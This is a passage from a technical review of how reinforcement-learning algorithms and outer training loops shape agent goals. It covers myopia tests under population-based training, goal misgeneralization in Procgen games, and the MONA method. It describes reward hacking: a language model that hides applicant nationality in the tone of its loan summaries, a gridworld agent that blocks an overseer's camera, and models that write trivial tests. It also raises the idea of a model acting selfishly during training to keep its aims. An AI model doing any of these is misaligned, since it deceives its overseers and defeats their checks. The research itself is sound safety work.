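| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more than cooperating on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one, but lowers the reward on the next step by a full point. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. The agent does not observe its previous move, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting.

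With a discount factor of zero, the agent should defect. An agent that cooperates gives up immediate reward for later reward that its training was supposed to leave out. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

Plain REINFORCE passed, and its update explains why. The agent gets one extra point if its previous move was cooperation, whichever move it makes now. That point strengthens whatever the agent happens to do, and the pushes towards cooperating and defecting cancel out on average. If $p$ is the probability of cooperating and $\theta$ the parameter that controls it, the average change in $\theta$ is

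$$\eta\,\frac{dp}{d\theta}\,\big(r_{\text{cooperate}} - r_{\text{defect}}\big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,\frac{dp}{d\theta}$$

The difference between the two rewards is −1/2 in both rows of the table, so the average push is always towards defection.

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Carlsmith discusses a similar dilemma and wonders whether an agent that gets more reward than expected, because it is in a favourable situation, might strengthen the policy that brought it there. That doesn't happen in this test, because the unexpected reward strengthens defection as readily as cooperation.

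### A second layer of selection

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which engineers use to tune a learner's settings automatically, to the same REINFORCE learner. This method runs many learners in parallel and compares them every $T$ steps. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then makes small random changes to every learner's settings, in this case the learning rate. Each learner's score was its reward on the last step of each $T$-step interval, taken from the same table as before. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate.

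One possible explanation is that the outer procedure gives credit over a longer span than the learner inside it. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop of REINFORCE, which adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the last $T$ steps. The agents learned to cooperate only when $T$ was greater than 1, as this explanation predicts.

But population-based training led to cooperation even when $T$ was 1 and the score covered a single step. This is likely because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it usually earns 0, while a habitual defector usually earns −1/2. Ranking learners by one step's reward therefore tends to put the cooperators on top.

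Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. Learner A switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the procedure copies A over learner B. On the next step, both defect. B earns 1/2 because it cooperated on the previous step, while A earns −1/2 because it defected. A now scores worst and B best, so the procedure replaces A with a copy of B, which changes nothing because both defect. If we continue the example, A and B both earn −1/2 on the following step while the other three still earn 0, and over the next few steps the procedure turns both defectors back into cooperators.

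A test with predictions instead of actions gave similar results. A predictor guesses two random numbers that both average 0, so its best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for one exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier. Predictors almost never learned to do this under ordinary gradient descent, but often did under population-based training.

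These tests suggest that a fair comparison has to count population-based training as part of the learning algorithm, although researchers usually regard it as a way to choose settings. If an experimenter tunes one agent with it and sets the other's learning rate by hand, the two may respond to reward over different time spans even though their discount factors are equal.

### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperated

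Q-learning failed the test even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues used a version that stores the average reward each move has earned and picks the move with the higher average. It moves at random 10% of the time. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

A random move can be either action, so an agent that currently favours one move makes it 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. If it favours cooperation, its cooperative moves follow another cooperation 95% of the time and earn 0. The remaining 5% follow a defection and earn −1. The estimate for cooperation therefore settles near

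$$0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times (-1) = -0.05$$

If the agent favours defection, most of its defections follow another defection, and the estimate for defection settles near

$$0.95 \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.45$$

Defection earns more after either previous move, but cooperation has the higher average here because the agent made the two moves in different circumstances. If it had made each move equally often after a cooperation and after a defection, the averages would be −1/2 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and it would defect.

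The agent doesn't settle on cooperation, however. While it cooperates, its occasional random defections earn about 0.45 on average, which raises its estimate for defection until it exceeds the one for cooperation and the agent starts to defect. Only the first defection earns 1/2, and each further one earns −1/2, so the estimate for defection soon falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07.

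We can use that figure to calculate how often the agent cooperates. Cooperation earns either 0 or −1, so an average of −0.07 means that 7% of cooperations followed a defection. Defection earns either 1/2 or −1/2, so the same average means that 43% of defections followed a cooperation. Over a long run, the agent must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so it cooperates about six times for every defection. That is a cooperation rate of 86%, which agrees with what Krueger and colleagues observed.

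According to the appendix, each agent started with an artificial memory of a defection that had earned −1/2, and with its previous move set to cooperation. Of the 30 agents started this way, 10 cooperated most of the time. Agents always learned to defect without a start of this kind. The cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they did not prove that it would last indefinitely. It also depends on hiding the previous move from the agent, because a Q-learning agent that could see that move would keep separate estimates for each row of the table and learn to defect in both.

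A theoretical result is consistent with this unstable behaviour. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises 2021 work by Bell and colleagues on environments in which rewards depend directly on the agent's policy. They showed that value-based agents in these environments can converge only to *ratifiable* policies, meaning those that remain the best choice given that the agent follows them. Steady cooperation in the dilemma isn't ratifiable, because an agent that always cooperates would earn more on any step by defecting. This suggests that Q-learning can fluctuate around cooperation but cannot converge to it.

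These agents learn at most two numbers, and Krueger and colleagues tested them only in the environment where they trained. An agent that cooperates in the dilemma has responded to later reward, but we can't tell from this test what it would pursue in other environments.

### Where an episode ends

Carlsmith uses these results to separate two meanings of "episode", a unit of training. The *intuitive* episode is whatever unit seems natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized* episode is the span over which training directly penalises an agent for ignoring the consequences of its actions. In the dilemma, each step looks like a complete episode, yet population-based training can reward an agent for what it did on earlier steps. Carlsmith concludes that researchers have to examine the details of a training process, and preferably run experiments, before assuming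 the two match.

For large language models, the question is still mostly a matter of argument. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* tentatively gives a 55% probability that near-future models that seek reward for its own sake will care only about the current episode. One reason is that training episodes may increasingly affect each other. If several copies of a model work on the same code but each is rewarded for its own part, a copy that stops to help the others loses reward, so training discourages helping. The copies then face much the same choice as the agent in the dilemma. But a model that understands this might behave selfishly during training to keep its wider aims, which an agent with one parameter can't do.

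### The news recommender and the swapping remedy

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return, and seeing an article always increases a reader's interest in its topic. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using the same random seeds for both sets.

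The simulation guarantees that readers change in both conditions. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, the mix of readers and their interests both changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. Because better predictions might themselves cause more change, Krueger and colleagues also compared the conditions at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger changes above 60% accuracy and smaller changes at low accuracy. This is reasonable evidence that the outer loop affected how the recommender gained its accuracy, but the simulation was crude, and the pattern held only when reader types started out about equally common and the mix of readers could change faster than their interests.

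The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then raises the score of the next learner, a competitor, instead of its own. In the dilemma, this reduced cooperation under population-based training to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step. With swapping, none of 30 Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time.

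Swapping recommenders between copies of the news service had no significant effect on how much the readers changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. The copies become less alike as their readers change, so a recommender that has adapted to one readership is repeatedly moved to a different one. Swapping works only while the copies stay similar, which limits its use in the settings that motivated it.

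### Shortening the span of credit on purpose

A 2025 method from Google DeepMind makes the span of credit an explicit part of the design. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. They were concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early action prepares the ground for a later one. An ordinary agent learns to maximise the sum of present and future rewards. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", an agent learns to maximise only

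$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer can recognise as useful in advance.

In one experiment, a language model handles invented loan applications. It first writes a summary, which loses points if it mentions the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the loan after reading only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct answer always matches nationality, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected, but matches the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most

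$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit. It learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone and to read that tone when it made its decision, without mentioning nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues then changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else, including the correct answer, the same. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. They ran each method five times.

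This is a close comparison of credit spans because both methods used the same rewards for the summary and the decision, and differed only in whether the reward for the decision could also change how the model wrote summaries. It's less clear that the two models had different goals. Both learned to make the decision that earned the most reward given the summary, but only ordinary training taught the model to write summaries that revealed nationality.

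The result also depends on how the overseer forms its judgement. In another version, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval score for the summary. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though it was still trained on one step at a time. Later reward influenced its training through the approval score, much as it did through the outer loop in the dilemma.

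### Varying the span in a gridworld

In a small grid called Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues could make finer changes to the number of steps over which agents optimised reward. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. But the agent can use one box to block the camera and then push both boxes into the hole. Agents that optimised over a single step pushed in one box as intended, and blocking the camera became more common as the number of steps grew.

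Farquhar and colleagues added the same approval signal to the points from the grid at every span, so only the span varied. They calculated the signal from a policy that already performed the task properly. When they removed it, agents needed a longer span to complete the task at all. Some of MONA's success therefore comes from the approval signal, which makes a short-sighted agent competent enough to be useful.

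Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives exact figures from the data released with the original experiment. Agents trained with ordinary PPO blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath also replaced the ideal approval signal with one learned from examples. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat. These were short pilot runs, mostly with one seed each.

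Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the contrast arose only because the MONA agent never happened to block the camera and so couldn't learn from doing so. They started MONA from a policy that always blocked it, and the agent unlearned the habit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. The method therefore does more than steer the agent away from trying the hack.

Looking further ahead doesn't always bring an agent closer to the highest total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that considers only one step takes a path worth 91 points in total. An agent that considers two steps takes the other path to reach a reward there, and ends up with −91. An experiment that compares only a very short and a very long planning span could therefore miss what happens in between.

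Changing the span sometimes made no difference. Farquhar and colleagues tried an auction game with two agents, expecting ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this but ended up bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same team, describes early versions of a programming task in which the model wrote its own tests and then the code to pass them. The model rarely tried to cheat in these versions, and both ordinary training and MONA produced acceptable behaviour. In the final version the model did try to cheat, and ordinary training taught it to write ten copies of one trivial test.

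## An actor and a critic that learned different proxies

Apart from the loan test, the experiments so far mostly examined agents in the environments where they had trained. To find out which outcome an agent pursues, an experimenter has to separate the rewarded object from whatever accompanied it during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this with simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They also found that the actor and critic of a single agent responded to different proxies, even though both had trained on the same reward and experience.

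### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

The games come from Procgen, a benchmark that generates a new layout for every level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and had no memory of earlier frames. By default, they trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward, and ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

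An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so they also worked out how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agent hit the coin slightly more often than that, which suggests that the coin still had some influence on it.

The maze game is the cheese example from the start of this article. When the cheese was placed at random, the agent still went to the top right corner. In a further test, the cheese was placed anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised Langosco and colleagues, because the corner was by then an unreliable guide to where the cheese was.

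Keys and Chests is also set in a maze. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and this delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying.

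A fourth task, also a maze, made the agent choose between an object's colour and its shape. In all four, Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a proxy if it was easier to detect than the rewarded outcome or came up more often. An agent can move right without recognising a coin, and in the training levels of Keys and Chests it has to pick up a key before every reward.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that the cheese still influenced where one of the maze agents went. This agent had been trained with cheese placed anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the path forks, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including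 the distance between the cheese and the fork. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the agent more, even when they accounted for the number of steps needed to get there.

They also found eleven places in the network that tracked the position of the cheese. Changing a single value in one of them, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, often sent the agent to a location the experimenters had chosen. The network had therefore learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner, depending on the maze. This resembles the context-dependent influences described by shard theory, and Turner is one of the paper's authors. A few test mazes aren't enough to compare algorithms, because two agents might both pursue the cheese and the corner but differ in how close the cheese has to be before they choose it over the corner.

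### Telling a goal from a broken routine

An agent that misses the cheese may simply be lost. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. Either it is an "agent" in a strict sense, pursuing some goal $R$, or it is a "device", following a fixed routine $d$ that maps whatever it observes to a move. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the candidate goals or routines:

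$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight that each goal or routine has before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new environment, the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$, meaning that the behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed routine. The same calculation shows which goals are most likely, since each goal gains credibility in proportion to how well it predicts the path.

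They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The candidate goals were "reach this square", one for each accessible square, and "reach the target, wherever it is". A routine could respond only to the type of square directly ahead. They then scripted four kinds of behaviour and calculated both probabilities. In the table, a smaller number means the explanation predicts the path better.

| Scripted behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it pursues a goal |
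|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Only the wanderer failed to qualify as pursuing a goal, as intended. But these paths were scripted, not produced by trained networks. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that it is hard to choose sensible starting weights for the goals. They inferred the Procgen agents' goals from behaviour in the probes.

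The definition also doesn't specify how low the reward has to be. One possible threshold comes from *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which counts an agent's performance as detrimental if it falls below the value expected without the agent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops a related measure that gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. The score is based on how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than random guessing does. If a mouse can go left or right and always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.19.

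The score depends on where the agent is tested and which outcomes the experimenter considers. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues leave it to future work to distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour in a particular environment. So this kind of score can't replace probes, and a comparison of algorithms would need the same probes and list of candidate goals for each.

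### What the critic had learned

All the Procgen agents used PPO, in which an actor chooses the moves and a critic predicts future reward. The critic affects the actor's training but doesn't choose moves. In these agents, the actor and the critic learned from the same reward and experience, and they were separate output stages on top of one shared network that processed the image.

Langosco and colleagues first tested what the CoinRun critic responded to by comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while the coin made no significant difference at any stage. A map of each pixel's influence showed that the end wall affected the estimate at least as much as the coin did.

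This left open whether the actor was also heading for the wall or just moving right, since the two look the same in an ordinary level. To find out, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. If the actor had generalised the same way as the critic, it would have stopped there or come back.

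The actor had thus learned to move right, while the critic had learned to give a high value to being at the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's proxy a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the actor learns from a critic that has itself learned the wrong feature. They conclude that the actor and the critic have different *inductive biases*, meaning tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. They add that this mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values.

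### Different updates or different outputs?

The actor and critic may pick up different cues because their updates fit different quantities. In CoinRun, moving right is usually a good idea wherever the agent is, so the actor has little need to recognise the wall. The critic must track how close the agent is to the coin, and the wall is a reliable sign of that.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from another Procgen game, Ninja. Two levels open with essentially the same scene against different backgrounds, and the best move in both is to the right. But a PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. The reward for finishing is 10, so with the discount of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the two opening scenes are worth

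$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$$

The critic can predict the difference only by using something that identifies the level, such as the background colour, while the actor can ignore the background.

More recent measurements support this account. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the actor and the critic separate networks and measured what information each extracted from Procgen images. Compared with a shared PPO network, the critic's network held 35% more information about which training level it was in, and the actor's held 20% less. The actor's network held 23% more information about which action had led from one image to the next, and the critic's held 48% less. They found similar specialisation in two other actor-critic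 algorithms. They didn't test what the agents pursued, so the link between different information and different proxies remains an inference.

If this explanation is right, the split inside the CoinRun agent would suggest that value-based and policy-gradient agents might acquire different goals from the same reward. PPO's critic learns by predicting reward, much as a value-based method does, while its actor learns by policy gradient.

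The other explanation is that the actor and critic learned different proxies because they produce different kinds of output, whatever update rule trains them. The simple pattern is "high near the wall" for a critic, which scores situations, and "go right" for an actor, which scores moves. A network that learned CoinRun by copying a human player's moves, without any reward, might run through the wall too.

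The permeable wall also exposed both the actor and the critic to unfamiliar inputs. The training levels ended at the wall, so the critic's lower estimates beyond it may show only that it was extrapolating to images unlike those it had learned from. Its high estimate at the wall was correct in training, where an agent at the wall was about to get the coin. If a goal is an outcome that an agent competently steers towards, then only the actor showed one in this test, because the critic made predictions but didn't steer the agent. The claim that the actor and critic had different goals goes further than the evidence, although they clearly relied on different proxies.

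A third network could separate the two explanations. It would have the same design as the actor but learn to predict the reward that follows each possible move, as Q-learning does. It would train on the actor's experience without choosing any actions itself. After training, the experimenter would let it choose the moves in levels with a permeable wall. If it stops at the wall while the actor runs through, the kind of output can't explain the difference, because both networks rank moves, and the update becomes the likely cause. If it also runs through, the split that Langosco and colleagues found probably came from comparing scores for situations with scores for moves.

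The third network would first have to complete ordinary levels, since an incompetent agent might stop at the wall simply from lack of skill. The experimenter would also need several seeds, and should repeat the test with a shared network and with separate ones. Using separate networks may itself impair learning. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier results in which an actor with its own network made no progress on many games because it no longer benefited from the critic's more informative training signal. But Garcin and colleagues found that, for PPO, separate networks outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters.

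Even with separate networks, the critic influences the actor. Garcin and colleagues added extra training objectives to the critic alone and found that the information in the actor's network often changed too. In PPO, this seems to be mainly because the critic affects which experience the actor later collects. They saw no sign that the actor had become better at extracting the same information from a given image. In CoinRun, the value the critic placed on the wall may therefore have helped train the actor to move right. Training another actor without a critic, for example with REINFORCE, would show whether it learns to move right anyway.

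The split also limits what we can learn about an agent from its critic. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay from January 2026, argues that to predict how an AI's values will generalise, we should ask which function its critic has learned. The essay is about model-based agents, and the argument makes sense for an agent that uses its critic to choose between plans. This approach would have failed for the CoinRun agent, because the critic's high estimate at the wall gave no reason to expect the actor to run through the wall.

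### When 2% of the levels are different

Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Moving it in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving it more often helped further. The algorithm, the network and the reward for the coin stayed the same, so a small change in the training data can have a large effect on what an agent pursues. This effect may be larger than that of changing the algorithm, but the researchers trained every Procgen agent with PPO, so they didn't compare the two effects.

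The 2% threshold doesn't hold for every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three simpler grid games and varied the share of training levels that separate the proxy from the rewarded outcome, from 0.001% to 10%. In their versions of the cheese maze and Keys and Chests, ordinary training still produced goal misgeneralization until the share reached about 10%. In the third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough to prevent it.

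They explain why rare levels may have so little effect. Suppose the total reward in a level is always between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the other levels, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the maximum. If $\alpha$ is 1%, it loses at most 0.01. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore end with an agent that ignores the cheese.

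Christiano's argument suggests that longer training should help, because it can close the remaining gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a slight improvement when they trained for much longer in the dish game. But there is no gap to close if the cheese is in the corner in every training level.

Their proposed remedy is to train more often on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on those levels more often. In the cheese maze, every version of this method produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of the original levels placed it away from the corner. The most advanced version, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share they tried.

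The method did worse when it had to estimate the best possible reward from the highest score so far. With this estimate, the most flexible version performed worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Levels with many keys have few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high score there by chance, and the method underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

All these agents used PPO, and only the choice of levels differed, so a comparison of algorithms has to control for that choice as well as for population-based training. Giving each algorithm the same set of levels may not be enough, because an off-policy algorithm that replays its most surprising experiences more often would learn more than PPO from the few levels with a misplaced coin. If it then went for the coin and PPO didn't, the cause might be the extra replays rather than how it assigns credit.

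## How much goals vary when the algorithm stays the same

Suppose a Q-learning agent goes to the cheese and a PPO agent goes to the corner. This difference is evidence about the algorithms only if two PPO agents would usually go to the same place. The best evidence on this comes from a maze in which agents have to choose between a colour and a shape.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at a random place in each maze. They then replaced the line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to get there. It seemed to have learned to pursue yellow objects rather than lines. Agents trained with other seeds behaved the same way.

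### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran this experiment with the original code. They found that the game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made the lines disappear completely about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. In many of the original trials, the agent may have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

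The researchers built a simpler version of the maze with pure colours, no dead ends and a fixed five-by-five grid. This cut the time to train an agent on a graphics processor from 40 hours to about 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. Every agent used PPO and the same network design. The first agent again preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

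To check whether each agent was still competent, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured the average number of steps it took to reach an object. A trained agent needs about 4 steps, and one that moves at random needs 96. They measured an agent's preference by the share of test levels in which it reached a particular object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time when the second object was invisible, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

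They then trained 100 agents with the same algorithm, network design and reward, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 levels. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most agents remained competent, so the differences were in what they pursued.

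### How an agent detects yellow

A computer image stores each pixel as three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from the red numbers or from the green ones, and it earns the same reward either way. On a black background, the two channels contain the following:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
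|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | A line | A line |
| Yellow gem | A gem | A gem |
| Red line | A line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | A line |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to pursue colour. The same agent may choose a green line over the gem, and so appear to pursue shape, because a green line looks exactly like the training line in that channel.

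To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents in mazes with black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, roughly half the agents favoured each, and many had only a weak preference, as if they used both channels. If the explanation is right, agents that favour the green line over the red one should also favour the yellow gem over the red line. They generally did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

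Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the line. These agents should have had no arbitrary choice to make, yet when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this. A possible clue is that agents trained this way seemed to avoid green and blue lines in other tests, perhaps because they mistook them for walls, and a yellow line also appears in the green channel.

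Most of the agents had probably learned to look for bright pixels in a particular channel, but an experimenter who probed them with only the red line or only the green line would miss this. The red line alone would suggest that nearly all the agents pursue colour, while the green line alone would suggest that some pursue colour and others pursue shape.

### Rare agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. Two did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another had no colour preference in any test and was always competent. One performed worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue, which is a loss of skill rather than a different goal. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow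 line while remaining highly competent.

The researchers found these agents by searching a large set of results for unusual ones, and such a search will always find some. But each agent's preference was measured on 1,000 levels, so its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, and a strong preference can't be a measurement accident. How often such preferences occur is much less certain, because a single case among 512 agents is compatible with a true rate several times higher or lower than 1 in 500. If the rate is 1 in 500, an experiment with ten runs per algorithm would have about a 2% chance of including such an agent in any given group of ten.

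### Underspecification

Agents can disagree like this because the training task is *underspecified*: many policies fit the training reward equally well and behave differently elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a definition that makes this precise. Let $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ on levels drawn from a distribution $\Lambda$. Training that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average may end at any policy in the set

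$$\Pi_\varepsilon = \{\pi : V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon\}$$

In the yellow-line maze, policies that use the red channel, the green channel or both all earn the same reward.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a way to detect underspecification in any trained system. The experimenter retrains the system with a different seed, or changes something else that shouldn't matter, and checks whether versions that score the same on ordinary tests perform differently on specially designed ones. Differences between the versions indicate underspecification. If all of them fail in the same way, the cause is more likely a mismatch between the training data and the task. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the training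 data that lead to different predictions on unfamiliar data.

Whatever room the reward leaves for the algorithm to affect goals, it also leaves for the seed, the network and the order of training.

### When shape matters more than colour

The preference for colour reversed in a later set of mazes, although the algorithm was still PPO. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then tested them on every pair from a set of 24 objects. Agents generally chose objects that matched their training goal in shape over those that matched it in colour. Either the different network design or the larger objects could explain the reversal. Each object filled a square of 16 by 16 pixels, whereas an object in the largest of the original mazes was only two or three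 pixels across, which leaves little shape to detect.

Each agent's choices were also consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young estimated a score for every object from three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 90% of the time. So an agent trained with only one object at a time still ranked the objects in a fairly orderly way, even though it had never had to choose between them.

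They then trained copies of these agents on a second object. The agents continued to favour features of the first object, even features that the second one lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new object's other feature. This somewhat supports Byrnes's view that an early attachment can last. It doesn't count against Christiano, though, because the mazes in the second stage contained only the new object. An agent that still favoured the old one lost no reward, so training did not push it to change.

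Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so a difference between two particular agents may be due to chance. Patterns across all 108 agents in this part of the study are more reliable. They leave value-based methods such as DQN to future work, so their results can't show whether another algorithm would favour the same features.

### Runs and episodes

An experimenter can test one trained agent in thousands of episodes, and the result will look very precise. Imagine an algorithm that produces two kinds of agent equally often. One kind reaches the green line first in 80% of levels and the other in 20%. After 1,000 test levels, the standard error of an agent's score is

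$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

or just over one percentage point. Now suppose that the experimenter trains two agents with this same algorithm, believing that they come from different ones. Half the time, their scores will differ by about 60 points. A statistical test that counts each episode as a separate observation will find overwhelming evidence of a difference between the algorithms, and adding episodes will only make the mistake look more certain.

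Each training run therefore counts as one observation of PPO. The 102 trials in the original maze are good evidence about the agent that took them, but a claim about PPO depends on how agents trained from the other seeds behaved.

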